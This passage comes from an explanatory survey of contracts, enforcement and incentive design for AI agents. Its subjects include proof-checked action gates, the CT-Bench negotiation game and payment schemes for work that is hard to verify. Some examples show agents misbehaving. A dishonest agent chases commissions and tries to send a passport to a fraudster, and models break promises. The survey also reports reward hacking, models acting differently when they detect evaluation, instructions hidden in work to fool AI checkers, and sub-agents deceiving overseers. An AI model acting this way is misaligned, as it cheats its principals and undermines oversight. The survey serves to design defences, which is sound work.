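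A simpler right, such as protection from being shut down, would do less in their model because it only moves value from humans to AI systems. Suppose the lone attacker gets 3,999 instead of 5,000. An AI system would submit rather than fight back only if it got at least 1,000, which leaves humans with at most 2,999. They would do better by leaving the AI system alone, so they have no reason to keep the arrangement. Trade avoids this problem because it increases the total value.

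In commerce, the proposal would also let a court collect damages from an AI agent's own account. A serious objection, which Kolt takes from the philosopher Matthew Oliver, is that an AI agent that cares about its own money has a conflict of interest whenever it works for someone else. The retailer's agent might turn down a good but risky deal to protect its own balance.

It is also unclear who would hold the rights. AXRP's interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) covers which AI systems should get rights, how to tell one from another, and how liability would work. A company can run a thousand copies of a model at once, and it is not obvious whether they would share one bank account or one debt. If the AI agent became liable in place of its principal, a company could send out poorly funded agents and let them go bankrupt.

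Salib and Goldstein say these rights are no panacea, and their argument depends on humans continuing to have something worth selling. In trade between firms, the problem the rights would solve mostly doesn't arise as long as a solvent principal is liable for each agent's agreements. The rights would matter more for AI systems that don't act on anyone's behalf.

### Checking every action before it runs

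*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a gate that lets an agent act only after the agent has proved that the action respects the contract. Such a gate does not depend on anyone's fear of punishment.

In their example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The agency runs its own agent, which the family cannot inspect. Three terms must hold at every moment:

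- Spending commitments, including fees, total at most €2,000.
- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The rating comes from a language model that reads photos and reviews. Both sides choose the model and its prompt when they sign, and agree to treat its rating as true. The agency earns €300, separate from the travel budget, once it has confirmed bookings for all three nights and the visa. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass before the agency has done this, the family gets the €300 back.

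The contract then runs as follows.

1. Both sides check the software of the Airlock, a sealed environment in which the agency's agent will work. The Airlock takes custody of the €300 and the passport. The agent can affect the outside world only through the contract's tools, which rate a hotel, book it, download email, send the passport and claim the payment.
2. Each time the agent wants to use a tool, it submits a request together with a proof, written in a formal language, that the request keeps the terms.
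3. The Airlock itself writes the statement that the agent has to prove, so the agent cannot prove something easier.
4. A small program checks the proof. If the proof is correct, the Airlock carries out the request. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent gets an error message and can try something else.
5. Between requests, the Airlock watches the deadline and ends the contract with a refund when necessary.

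The statement in step 3 is roughly ∀s′: D(s, s′) ⇒ C(s′). The present situation, as the contract's records describe it, is s. D is a model of the tool that lists every situation s′ its use could lead to, and C(s′) means that all the terms hold in s′. So the whole statement means that the terms will still hold whatever the tool might do. The agent has to prove this for every situation that fits what it can see, and also allow for changes while the Airlock checks the proof.

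Suppose the agent has already committed €900. It can prove that a booking with a maximum charge of €1,100 is safe, because the total cannot exceed the €2,000 limit, but no such proof exists for a maximum of €1,101. The contract doesn't need a separate limit for each night, so the agent can divide the budget as it likes.

The model must also list at least one possible outcome. Otherwise any request the model did not cover would pass the gate, because a statement about every outcome is automatically true when there are no outcomes. The model for the payment claim lists outcomes only for situations where the trip is booked and the visa granted, so this requirement means the agent has to prove that the work is complete before it can collect the €300.

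Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the process with a dishonest agent. It first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, but the request fails because the hotel has no rating yet. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same recorded 5. It then has the Hotel Aurora rated, gets an 8 and books it for €900. Later an email, supposedly from the visa office, tells the agent to send the passport to an unknown address. The agent tries, but the Airlock blocks the request because the recipient is not the consulate. The agent also claims payment while the visa is pending, and the claim fails. Once the visa arrives, the agent proves that the work is complete and receives the €300 without the family's approval.

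The Airlock does not need to detect the commission or the fraudulent email. It would block the same requests from an honest agent that had made a mistake. Ordinary permission rules can also stop a malicious agent, but whoever writes them has to anticipate every situation in which a permitted action could do harm. With the Airlock, the parties state only what must remain true and leave the reasoning to the agent.

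### What the proofs leave open

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the terms hold in the contract's records from start to finish, whatever the agent requests. They also prove that the contract can end in only three ways: it never starts, it pays out after the agent has proved completion, or it terminates as agreed. They provide definitions and proofs in Lean, a language for mathematics that a computer can check. The results assume that the checker is sound, that the Airlock runs as designed and that the agent has no other way to act.

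Two further assumptions concern the world outside the Airlock. The first is that the formal terms capture what the parties meant. A contract might require a flight and a hotel but omit the requirement that their dates match, and an agent could then fulfil it with a useless trip. The second is that the rating model's verdicts are reliable. A hotel could write its description to get a better rating from the model. Recording the verdict stops the agent from asking the model again until it gets a better one, but it also makes a manipulated verdict permanent unless the contract allows a review.

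The other assumption is that the tools' models are accurate. If a hotel can add a fee above the agreed maximum, the records may show €2,000 while the family pays €2,150. The proof is still valid, but it relies on a model that leaves out the extra fee. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest recording who is responsible for each assumption and what happens if it fails. This relies on the older enforcers again, since a booking service that breaks its promise about fees has to answer to a court, an insurer or whoever holds its deposit.

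A gate is also much better at stopping actions than at getting work done. If the agency's agent does nothing for 30 days, it breaks none of the three terms. The family gets its €300 back but has no trip. Only the payment gives the agency a reason to work, as with ordinary escrow.

So far this is a design with proofs, for one agent under one contract. Ciliberto and colleagues leave practical testing to later work. They expect AI provers to do much of the proof writing, since language models can now find formal proofs at scale. If so, the harder part is likely to be writing terms that express what the parties intend. In the dataset deal, an agent could easily prove that 95% of the sample labels match, but that wouldn't show that the data company took care over the sarcastic reviews outside the sample.

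### Promises and contracts in CT-Bench

Language models can also write their own contracts in conversation. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests what form the terms should take, using CT-Bench, a board game for two models.

Both players start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. To enter a square, a player gives up a chip of the same colour. The start and goal squares are green, and seven of the others are red and seven are blue. One player has 14 red chips, the other has 14 blue chips, and each also has two green chips. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and a player that doesn't gets nothing. A player that takes a shortest route using only its own chips ends with 70 points. It can end with more if the other player gives up chips for some of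 its moves, but their combined score can't exceed 140.

Each player could reach the goal alone on 20 of the 80 boards, neither could on another 20, and only the red player could on the remaining 40. Six models (GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama models and two Qwen models) each played against copies of themselves. Their instructions were to be selfish and to cooperate only for their own benefit.

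In the main version of the game, players could not hand over chips in advance. They could only promise to spend chips on some of each other's later moves, and could refuse when the time came. Without contracts, an average of 32% of these promises went unfulfilled, ranging from 1% for Haiku to 94% for the smaller Qwen model.

Before play, the models could also negotiate a contract in one of three forms.

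- In a coded contract over squares, a judge model turned the negotiation into a list of squares and who would pay for them. If both players accepted the list, the game software made the payments automatically. A player that could not pay scored zero.
- In a coded contract over points, each player agreed to give the other up to 20 points on reaching the goal, and the software transferred them at the end.
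- In a natural-language contract, there was no list. The judge model reread the whole negotiation at each move and decided whether the agreement covered it.

The averages over all 80 boards were as follows.

| | Combined score, as share of maximum | Both players finished | Promises unfulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No contract** | 77% | 60% | 32% |
| **Coded, squares** | 89% | 79% | 29% |
| **Coded, points** | 78% | 62% | 30% |
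| **Natural language** | 75% | 57% | 33% |

The last column, which counts promises made outside the contract, hardly changes. The coded contracts over squares evidently helped by replacing promises, and did little to make the models keep the promises that remained.

The difference between the forms of contract was greatest on boards where neither player could finish alone. There, both players finished in 79% of games with coded contracts over squares, 61% with no contract, and 46% with natural-language contracts, which the judge had to interpret.

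Wyse and colleagues attribute this to the players' reasoning, since the agreements were about equally good. Under both forms, the contract covered about 1.3 squares per player, but each player needed two chips from the other, so they usually had to make further promises during the game to finish. With coded contracts they proposed 3.0 such deals per game and accepted 1.4, compared with 1.4 and 0.7 with natural-language contracts. When models declined to trade, they cited the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time under natural language and 74% under code. They seem to have relied on an agreement that was not enough to reach the goal. A list of squares may make it easier to notice what the contract leaves out.

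The judge model, the larger of the two Qwen models, seems to have contributed little to the failure. Wyse and colleagues found only three errors among the 1,155 moves it approved, each time because it confused a square with a nearby one. This check could not reveal moves the judge wrongly refused, but the similar number of squares covered under both forms suggests there were few. Still, deciding whether a conversation mentioned a particular square is easy, so the result is little evidence of how well a model would judge careful labelling or handle a party trying to mislead it.

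On the boards where only the red player could finish alone, coded contracts over squares raised the blue player's average score by 68% but brought the red player no significant gain. A shrewder red player would have demanded something in return for its help. Only 6% of these games ended with both players doing better than they could have alone.

Wyse and colleagues also paired different models on the boards where neither player could finish alone. When the smaller Qwen model moved first against GPT-4.1, it kept 6 of its 102 promises, while GPT-4.1 kept 34 of 43. Qwen averaged 51.5 points and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2. Coded contracts over squares raised both averages, to 65.2 and 48.5. Haiku kept all 81 of its promises to GPT-4.1, and the same contracts slightly lowered that pair's combined score. When Haiku played against itself on these boards without a contract, it averaged 70 points per player,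 the most a pair can average. It averaged only 65 with a coded contract over squares and 39 with a natural-language contract.

Enforcement thus helped when the partner was unreliable and was a small burden when the partner was reliable. An agent that meets a stranger doesn't know which kind of partner it has, so it has good reason to want a contract despite the burden.

The models are from 2025, and most played each board only once under each form of contract. Newer models may well detect the gaps in a natural-language agreement, so its poor results could be temporary. Contracts in the game were also unusually easy to enforce, because the software recorded every move and every chip.

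## Outcomes that no enforcer can verify

Few deals leave as full a record as the games in CT-Bench. In the dataset deal, nobody can show the enforcer how much care went into the sarcastic reviews. The parties have to tie payments to something the enforcer can check and hope it reflects what they care about.

### What a payment can depend on

| Term | What the enforcer can check | What stays hidden |
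|---|---|---|
| **Delivery time** | The time stamp on the files | Very little |
| **Resource use** | Hours, calls and tokens (the chunks of text by which providers bill), if a trusted meter counts them | Whether the agent spent them usefully |
| **Passing a test** | The result | Everything the test leaves out |
| **Quality** | The opinion of an expert, at a price | Whether a defensible label is also a careful one |
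| **Care** | Sometimes, which program ran | How well the agent used the program |
| **Confidentiality** | A leak that someone has found | Every other copy |

Cryptography can make a few of the hidden facts verifiable. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs, which let a seller show that a particular program ran correctly on some data without revealing the data. The data company could use one to prove that it ran the strong model it had promised. The proof would take extra computing and wouldn't show that the company gave the model sensible instructions. Running the work in a sealed environment like the Airlock also makes secret copying harder.

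Other tasks cannot be checked at all. Tomašev and colleagues rank computer code and mathematical proofs among the easiest work to check and open-ended research among the hardest. They treat taste as a separate difficulty, because no fact determines whether a logo is compelling.

### Paying for a result

Suppose a buyer hires an agent for a job that costs the agent's company 10 to do carefully and nothing to do carelessly. Careful work is worth 100 to the buyer, and careless work is worth 20. The enforcer cannot tell them apart directly, but it has a check that passes 90% of careful work and 60% of careless work. The contract pays a bonus for passing, and the hired side has nothing that anyone could take if the work fails, a condition economists call limited liability.

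With a bonus of b, the seller earns an average of 0.9b − 10 from careful work and 0.6b from careless work. Careful work is at least as profitable only if 0.3b is at least 10, so the bonus has to be at least 33.3. At that minimum, the buyer expects to pay 30 and keep 70, which is better than the 20 it would get from careless work even if it paid nothing. The seller expects to have 20 left after its costs. If the seller's care were verifiable, the buyer could get the same work for 10.

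The smallest bonus that works is the cost of care divided by the gap between the two pass rates. If the check passes 85% of bad work, the gap shrinks to 5 points and the bonus rises to 200. The buyer would then expect to pay 180 for work worth 100, so it gives up on careful work, and the surplus falls from 90 to at most 20. If bad work passes as often as good work, no bonus makes care worthwhile.

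The buyer also has to know the pass rates. If it offers a bonus of 33.3 and bad work in fact passes 65% of the time, care earns the seller only 8.3 more on average and still costs 10. The seller therefore does careless work, and the buyer pays 21.7 on average for something worth 20. Dütting and colleagues warn that optimal contracts are generally sensitive to small errors of this kind.

Their survey also gives a rule for which results to pay for when a test has several grades. In their example, an agent can do nothing, make a modest effort at a cost of 1, or make a full effort at a cost of 2. The modest effort is equally likely to produce a middling or a top result, while the full effort produces the top result five times in six. The best contract for the buyer pays 3 for the top result and nothing for the middling one, even though the middling one has some value, because paying for it would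 reward the modest effort more than the full one. A simpler contract that gives the agent a fixed share of the value leaves the buyer with at most 3 instead of 3.5, but it is more robust when the buyer doesn't know everything the agent could do.

### What a bond demands

A bond, meaning money the seller deposits and loses if the work fails, can make the deal workable even with the poor check. Suppose the contract pays 30 if the work passes and takes 170 from the bond if it fails. Passing is still worth 200 more to the seller than failing, as the poor check requires. Careful work now earns 27 − 17 = 10 on average, which just covers its cost. Careless work earns 25.5 − 25.5 = 0. The seller breaks even either way, so a slightly higher payment for passing makes careful work the better choice. The buyer keeps nearly the whole surplus of 90.

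The seller has to lock up 170 for a job that costs it 10, and it will lose the 170 on one in ten of the jobs it does carefully. A company with thousands of jobs can absorb those losses because they average out. But a new company that can fund only one bond may go bankrupt the first time it is unlucky, even if it did everything right.

This arrangement requires even more of the enforcer. The verdict moves 200 between the parties, while the whole deal creates only 90. A buyer with good work gains 200 by making the check fail, and a seller with bad work gains the same by making it pass, so either could afford to spend more on corrupting the verdict than the deal is worth. If forfeited bonds go to a charity instead of the buyer, a buyer that gets good work failed gains only the 30 it saves. But then the two parties together lose an average of 17 on each careful job, and the seller still gains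 200 from a false pass.

A seller can also trick an AI checker by hiding instructions in its work that tell the model to approve it, which Tomašev and colleagues list among the threats. They propose combining bonds with a dispute procedure. The work counts as accepted unless the buyer challenges it within a set period and posts a matching bond, which should discourage frivolous complaints. A panel of human experts or AI agents settles whatever a program cannot. The panel may judge the labels better than a simple test does, but it cannot observe the care that went into them any more than the test can.

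### When the agent works for the test

In the cases so far, the test was inaccurate, but taking care always improved the odds of passing. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) examined jobs with several parts, only some of which the test covers. Paying for the measured parts then draws effort away from the others. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect the pupils' curiosity and their ability to express themselves.

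Suppose the retailer in the dataset deal rents ten hours of the data company's model for a flat fee. The agent running the model can spend that time on plain reviews or on sarcastic ones. For each kind, the first five hours add $4,000 of value and the next five add $500. An agent with no reason to favour either kind splits the time evenly and produces $8,000 of value. If the retailer instead pays by the score on a sample that contains only plain reviews, the agent spends all ten hours on those, which raises the score but reduces the value to $4,500.

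Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed wage can be better than a bonus when an important part of the job is not measured. The flat fee works here because a meter can verify the ten hours. If the data company could skip the hours undetected and keep the fee, the retailer would again have to choose between a misleading bonus and no incentive.

In machine learning the same problem is called reward hacking: a system exploits loopholes in how its designers measure performance, and scores well without doing what they wanted. This can happen even if an AI agent has no interest in money, because its training or instructions can favour the score. Tomašev and colleagues also cite experiments from 2024 and 2025 in which leading language models could detect that they were being evaluated, and could tailor their behaviour to the evaluation while keeping different capabilities elsewhere. A labelling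 agent with that ability might recognise the 500 sample reviews and take care over those alone. These experiments were controlled tests of capability and safety, not paid jobs, so they are evidence that models can adapt to a test, but not of how often commercial agents do so.

An easy precaution is to draw the sample at random from all 100,000 reviews after delivery. The agent then cannot know which labels will be checked, and the sample will include sarcastic reviews roughly in proportion to their number. But somebody still has to label the new sample, and both sides have to trust that person to recognize sarcasm.

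### Services that the buyer can leave at any time

Most AI work is sold as an ongoing service. Customers subscribe or pay as they go, and they leave when they are dissatisfied or no longer need it. Providers can secretly send requests to a cheaper model than the one they advertise. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that two standard ways of paying for quality fail when customers are free to leave.

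One option is to pay for each success. Suppose the customer has one hard problem and leaves once it is solved. The provider receives one payment whichever model it uses, so it picks the model with the lower cost per success. On a coding benchmark, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 61% of tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 50%, but Opus cost 3.36 times as much per task. The first success therefore costs about 2.75 times as much with Opus, so the provider uses Sonnet.

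The other is to pay a large sum only if every task succeeds. For a fixed number of tasks, this is the cheapest way to reward the use of the better model, because success on every task is the strongest evidence that the provider used it. But a customer that leaves at the first failure never pays anything. The provider can foresee this, so it has no reason to pay for the better model.

Velasevic and colleagues propose a contract that pays the provider a fixed sum when the customer leaves, provided that the record up to then is at least as likely under the promised model as under the cheap one. With the two Claude models, each pass multiplies the ratio of the cheap model's likelihood to the promised model's by 0.82 (0.50/0.61), and each failure multiplies it by 1.28 (0.50/0.39). The provider is paid if the final ratio is 1 or less, which requires a pass rate of about 56% or more, roughly halfway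 between the two models' rates.

They prove that no contract with a smaller maximum payment works for every way of leaving. For any given exit rule, the sum has to be at least

(extra cost of the promised model up to the exit) / (statistical distance between the two models' records at the exit),

and the contract uses the largest such figure over all the exit rules the customer might follow. The distance runs from 0, if the records look the same under both models, to 1, if they never overlap. For a single job with the 90% and 60% pass rates above, it is 0.3, and the formula gives 10/0.3 = 33.3 again.

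An honest provider can still have an unlucky record. The parties can protect the provider by withholding payment only if the record is, say, more than ten times as likely under the cheap model. An honest provider then goes unpaid at most 10% of the time, no matter when the customer leaves, but the customer has to commit a larger sum.

If the customer also doesn't know the pass rates of the provider's models, it can keep a running score that starts at 1. If the provider has promised a pass rate of at least 60%, each failure might multiply the score by 1.6 and each pass by 0.6. When the true pass rate is 60%, the average multiplier is 0.4 × 1.6 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1, so the score doesn't tend to rise. A score above 10 is strong evidence that the provider has broken its promise.

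These results come from theory and from calculations with benchmark figures, not from contracts with real providers. The contracts guarantee that a provider earns more by running the promised model than the cheap one, but not that it makes a profit. Each contract is designed to deter one particular substitute, and in a synthetic example it failed to deter some others, including ones that were both worse and more expensive. In the Claude family, a contract designed to stop a provider from replacing Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 3.7 happened to deter substitution with every other model on the leaderboard too. Velasevic and colleagues also assume that the customer has enough bargaining power to set the terms, which few individual subscribers have. The contract takes the quality test as given, so a provider that tunes its cheap model to the test can still be paid.

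### Limits on what an agent may use

Resource use is much easier to verify. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) begins with an incident from late 2025, in which two agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. The paper's contracts cap tokens, calls, money and time. A program outside the agent tracks usage and halts the work when it reaches a cap, so enforcement doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. The main weakness is that a call's token count is known only after the call has finished. In one trial, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the program stopped it.

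They tested the ceilings on 70 programming problems, with one agent writing code and another reviewing it. Without a contract, the pair used an average of 34,606 tokens per problem and solved 60% of the problems. With a contract, it used 3,461 tokens per problem and solved 52.9%. The difference in success was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. The contract also allowed three rounds of revision instead of six and warned the agents about their remaining budget, so it is unclear how much each measure saved.

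Ceilings protect a buyer from waste but not from careless work, because a data company that secretly runs a cheap model uses less than its allowance. A minimum would be just as easy to get around, since an agent can waste tokens. Ye and Tan also include weighted success criteria in their contracts, and a contract counts as fulfilled when the weights of the criteria met add up to at least a set threshold. These terms need careful drafting, because if the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the threshold is 0.8, an agent can ignore the last criterion.

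Budgets are well suited to delegation because an agent that hires others can divide its own budget among them, and a program can check that the parts do not exceed the whole. In 50 trials with a team of three research agents, no division exceeded the original budget.

### Chains of delegated work

Rewarding careful work can become much more expensive when several agents share a job and only the finished product is checked. Suppose the job worth 100 is now divided among five agents, each of which can do its part carefully at a cost of 2. The product passes the check 90% of the time if all five are careful, and each careless part lowers this by 6 points, down to 60% if all five are careless. Each agent therefore needs a bonus of 2/0.06 = 33.3 when the product passes to make care worthwhile. With five bonuses paid 90% of the time, the buyer would expect to pay 150, which is more than the work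 is worth and five times as much as when one agent did the whole job.

Now suppose each part has its own check, which passes 90% of careful parts and 60% of careless ones. A bonus of 6.7 is enough for each agent, and the expected total is 30 again. This is the best argument for a rule that Tomašev and colleagues call contract-first decomposition. Under this rule, the delegator hands over a task only if someone can verify its outcome precisely. Otherwise, the delegator keeps splitting the task until an available check, such as a formal proof or an automated test, can verify each piece.

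The rule works well when the quality of the whole depends only on the quality of each part, but often it also depends on how the parts fit together. Five agents could each label 20,000 reviews consistently and pass their own checks, while using five different definitions of "negative". The combined dataset would be inconsistent, and no single check would have caught it. Somebody has to verify that the parts fit together, and that may be as hard as judging the whole. Splitting the work also spreads the retailer's data among more agents, any of which could keep a copy.

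Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that negotiation, drafting and checking can cost more than a small task is worth, so they would let short, low-risk tasks skip the procedure. For subjective work, they fall back on the bonds and panels described above. Their framework is a proposed design, and the rule seems most useful for deciding what to delegate, since it cannot make every task checkable.

Checking gets harder still when agents hire one another in sequence. Suppose the retailer's agent A hires B, and B passes part of the work to C. A has no contract with C and may not even know who C is, since B has reasons to keep its suppliers secret. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B check C's work, sign a report on it, and send the report to A with the finished product. A then verifies B's own work and the signed report. If C's part causes a loss, A claims against B, and B claims against C.

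The signature proves who made the report, but not that the report is true. If checking uses resources and A cannot tell whether B did it, B has the same temptation to shirk as the seller in the first example. B also wants the product accepted, so it has little to gain from reporting a fault that A would never notice. Having an outside party certify B's procedures would help, but A would then depend on the certifier's care. Holding B liable protects A better, as long as B can pay and A can eventually prove that something went wrong.

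Even a supervising agent within a single system sees only part of what its sub-agents do. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) give several reasons in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. Each sub-agent reads material that the supervisor never sees, and the supervisor could not fit all of it into its limited context window. The supervisor also usually sees only an explanation written after the answer, not the reasoning behind it. These gaps can do harm when a sub-agent's aims differ from the supervisor's, and Rauba and colleagues point to recent experiments in which language models concealed information or deceived their overseers.

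### Turning shared knowledge into evidence

Sometimes both parties know the quality but can't prove it. In 1988 the economists John Moore and Rafael Repullo devised a game meant to get them to report it truthfully. The enforcer doesn't need to know the quality, because it only records what the parties announce and transfers money accordingly, which even a simple program can do.

Suppose a good is worth 14 to the buyer if its quality is high and 10 if it is low. The buyer and seller both know the quality, and they want the price to equal that value. They agree on the following procedure.

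1. The buyer announces a value. If it announces 14, it pays 14 and the game ends.
2. If the buyer announces 10, the seller can accept this and receive 10, or challenge it.
3. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9 and can then buy the good at a test price of 12.
4. If the buyer takes the offer, the seller receives the 12 and the fine. If the buyer refuses, there is no sale and the seller has to pay a fine of 9 as well.

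The gains after a challenge are these:

| | Buyer takes the offer | Buyer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **True value 14** | buyer −7, seller 21 | buyer −9, seller −9 |
| **True value 10** | buyer −11, seller 21 | buyer −9, seller −9 |

The buyer has already paid the fine when it decides on the offer, so it accepts only if the good is worth more than 12. A challenge therefore earns the seller 21 instead of 10 if the buyer lied, but costs the seller 9 if the buyer told the truth, so the seller challenges only lies. A buyer with a high-quality good would lose 7 by lying, so it announces 14 and breaks even. In equilibrium nobody challenges or pays a fine, but both sides must have 9 on deposit in case they have to pay one.

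All this relies on both sides knowing the value for certain, and each knowing that the other knows. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) introduces a tiny chance of error. (Its version has a test price of 6, and a coin toss for the good if the buyer refuses, but the reasoning is the same.) Each side receives a signal of the value that is almost always right, and the buyer's is more accurate than the seller's.

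Suppose buyers always tell the truth under these conditions. A seller with a high signal who hears the buyer announce 10 infers that the buyer's signal was low. Because the buyer's signal is more reliable, the seller concludes that its own was probably wrong. A challenge would then probably cost it 9, so it accepts 10. But a buyer with a high signal can work this out, and announces 10 as well. Always telling the truth therefore cannot be an equilibrium strategy for buyers, however small the chance of error. Aghion and colleagues show that this pattern of signals also rules out any equilibrium in which the parties tell the truth nearly all the time. With another pattern, there is an equilibrium in which the buyer always announces 10 and the seller never challenges.

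Their general result covers any game of this type with finitely many moves. If the parties want an outcome that violates a condition called Maskin monotonicity, arbitrarily small doubts about the facts can create an additional, bad equilibrium. The condition requires the outcome to stay the same unless someone has come to like it less compared with the alternatives. A price that rises with quality violates it, because a buyer is at least as happy to pay 10 for a better good. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, objects that the result allows for too many kinds of doubt, since each party usually knows its own preferences best. Restricting the doubts in this way is reasonable, but truth-telling fails in the first example even though the buyer knows better than the seller what the good is worth to it.

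People do not play these games well even when both sides know exactly what the good is worth. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2016) found in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* that a substantial number of participants lied under these conditions.

Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2014), in *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*, tested a version in which the seller first chose how much effort to put into the good. Buyers usually understated the value slightly, and sellers rarely challenged them. Sellers had good reason not to, because buyers refused the test price about 80% of the time, even when accepting it would have earned them money. The main motive seems to have been retaliation. A buyer that has just paid a large fine can make the seller pay one too, at little further cost to itself. When pairs could choose whether to use the game, most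 opted out. When Fehr and colleagues tried a much smaller fine, only 34.5% of announcements were truthful, and 36% of pairs kept the game when they had the choice.

Later designs did better. In *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) added the wish to retaliate to the theory and used it to develop a game that achieved high rates of truth-telling. In *Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work*, Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023) had the parties report simultaneously and proved that their game still works when the parties have small doubts about the facts. In the laboratory, it produced more truth-telling and more surplus than several earlier designs, and people were willing to use it when given the choice.

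The participants in these experiments were people, and AI agents may fail for different reasons. An agent with firm instructions to maximise its principal's money should take the test price whenever that is profitable, so retaliation may matter less. Doubt probably matters more, because the retailer's agent and the data company's agent run on different models and read different files, and each may be unsure how the other would judge a sarcastic review. A game that works only when both are certain suits them poorly, so designs like that of Chen and colleagues are more promising.

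## Events that the contract does not foresee

In the deals considered so far, the contract at least named the thing in dispute, even when nobody could prove the facts. Agents also run into events for which their contract has no usable term, or has the wrong one. This can happen in four ways:

- Nobody thought of the event. In the dataset deal, neither agent considered that a regulator might order the retailer to delete every review by a minor.
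- The agents thought of it, but writing it down would cost too much. The reviews might come in 60 languages, concern 200 product lines and have ten kinds of file fault. Each of the 120,000 combinations would justify a slightly different price.
- The agents know what they want to achieve but cannot yet describe it. Suppose the retailer also orders a new method for spotting fake reviews. If the agents could describe the method in the contract, there would be no research left to do.
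- A term covers the event and gives the wrong result. The data company has to delete duplicates, so its agent deletes 3,000 reviews by different customers who all wrote "Great product".

*Williamson Meets Hart* (Casas-Arce and Kittsteiner, 2008) models this last problem. A buyer and a seller try to describe an improved product, and with some probability the seller finds a loophole that lets it make a different product that also fits the description. A wrong term can do more harm than a missing one, because a judge can fill a gap without contradicting anything the parties agreed, but has to overrule their words to correct a wrong term. A program that moves funds will apply the wrong term as written.

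### Why missing events might not matter

In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole argue that parties who cannot describe future events may lose nothing by it. Events matter to the parties only through the gains and losses they bring. So a contract can set out the gains and losses, and the parties can fill in the physical details once they know them. The argument has three main premises:

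1. The parties can foresee their payoffs. They know how much they might gain or lose, how likely each amount is, and how the odds depend on what they invest, even if they cannot say which events would be responsible.
2. Afterwards, both parties know what has happened. The enforcer need not know what an action is worth to them, but it can check whether a proposed action is possible.
3. The parties can commit themselves to a procedure for reporting what happened, and will not renegotiate the result.

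The agents expect a working method for spotting fake reviews to be worth $10,000 to the retailer, and one that doesn't work to be worth nothing. The data company can make a quick search, which costs nothing and succeeds 30% of the time, or a thorough one, which costs $3,000 and succeeds 80% of the time. The enforcer cannot tell which search the company made.

The agents sign a contract that does not describe the method. When the search is over, the data company presents a method, and the retailer either takes it for $7,000 or declines it and pays nothing. The retailer takes a working method and declines a useless one. The data company expects $2,600 from a thorough search (0.8 × 7,000 − 3,000) and $2,100 from a quick one, so it searches thoroughly. The retailer expects $2,400. Together they expect $5,000, as much as if they had been able to describe the method from the start.

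A fixed price is enough here because the agents know in advance what a working method is worth. If they don't, the price has to depend on values that only they will know. For this case, Maskin and Tirole use a game of announcements and challenges like Moore and Repullo's. Their contract refers to future actions by number. Later, one party announces which action each number stands for and what it is worth to each side, and the other can challenge any part of this. The parties rarely need to go through the full procedure. In a shorter version, one party proposes a single action and the other accepts, because both know how the full procedure would end.

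The theorem has an exception for facts that don't affect what either party wants, and this matters for hired work. Suppose a worker produces a widget that turns out blue if the worker made an effort and red if not, and nobody cares about the colour. If the parties had foreseen the colours, they could have made payment depend on a blue widget, which would have rewarded effort perfectly. If they didn't foresee them, no later game can bring the colour into the contract, because by then it doesn't affect what either of them wants. They have to pay for quality instead, so the worker bears the risk that quality is poor despite the effort. Similarly, a labelling agent might leave some trace in its files when it works carelessly, but the retailer can use the trace only if the contract mentions it. Maskin and Tirole acknowledge that contracts which pay for signs of effort often depend on facts of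 this kind.

### Can the parties foresee their payoffs?

Economists explain gaps in contracts with models in which the parties cannot list future events but can still calculate what each investment will earn them on average. *Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 1999) points out that these two assumptions are in tension, because anyone who can make the calculation already knows enough to write a contract about payoffs.

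An obvious objection is that real parties cannot make the calculation either. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, concedes that it may be too much to expect people to forecast their payoffs, and calls bounded rationality a potentially fruitful explanation of gaps in contracts. At the time, neither Maskin nor Tirole knew of a satisfactory model of bounded rationality. The theorem is therefore more a reason for economists to look for a better explanation of gaps than a claim that gaps are harmless.

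The reply is stronger for some kinds of gap than for others. The agents cannot describe a new method for spotting fake reviews, but the data company may have run fifty similar projects and have a fair idea of the odds. But if neither agent had ever considered anything like an order to delete reviews by minors, it would be missing from their estimates as well as from their contract.

More capable AI agents should make this premise more realistic for familiar kinds of trouble. An agent with records of thousands of deals can estimate how often projects fail and what failure costs, even without knowing why the next one will fail. Those records are much less useful for new kinds of events. They may also quickly go out of date in markets that AI agents are changing.

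### Will both parties know what happened?

The second premise is easier to defend for the retailer's new method, which each side can try on old reviews, than for cases where each agent sees only its own principal's files. Maskin and Tirole conjecture that their result extends to private information, so that being unable to describe events would not add to the losses that private information already causes. But Aghion and colleagues showed that even tiny doubts about the facts can disrupt a game of announcements and challenges.

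Capable agents would probably be better than people at following such a game and at judging whether a method works. They would also be better at hiding a fault. Greater intelligence does not give the retailer's agent access to the data company's logs, so whether this premise holds depends more on what the parties agree to disclose than on how capable their agents are.

### Can they rule out a new deal?

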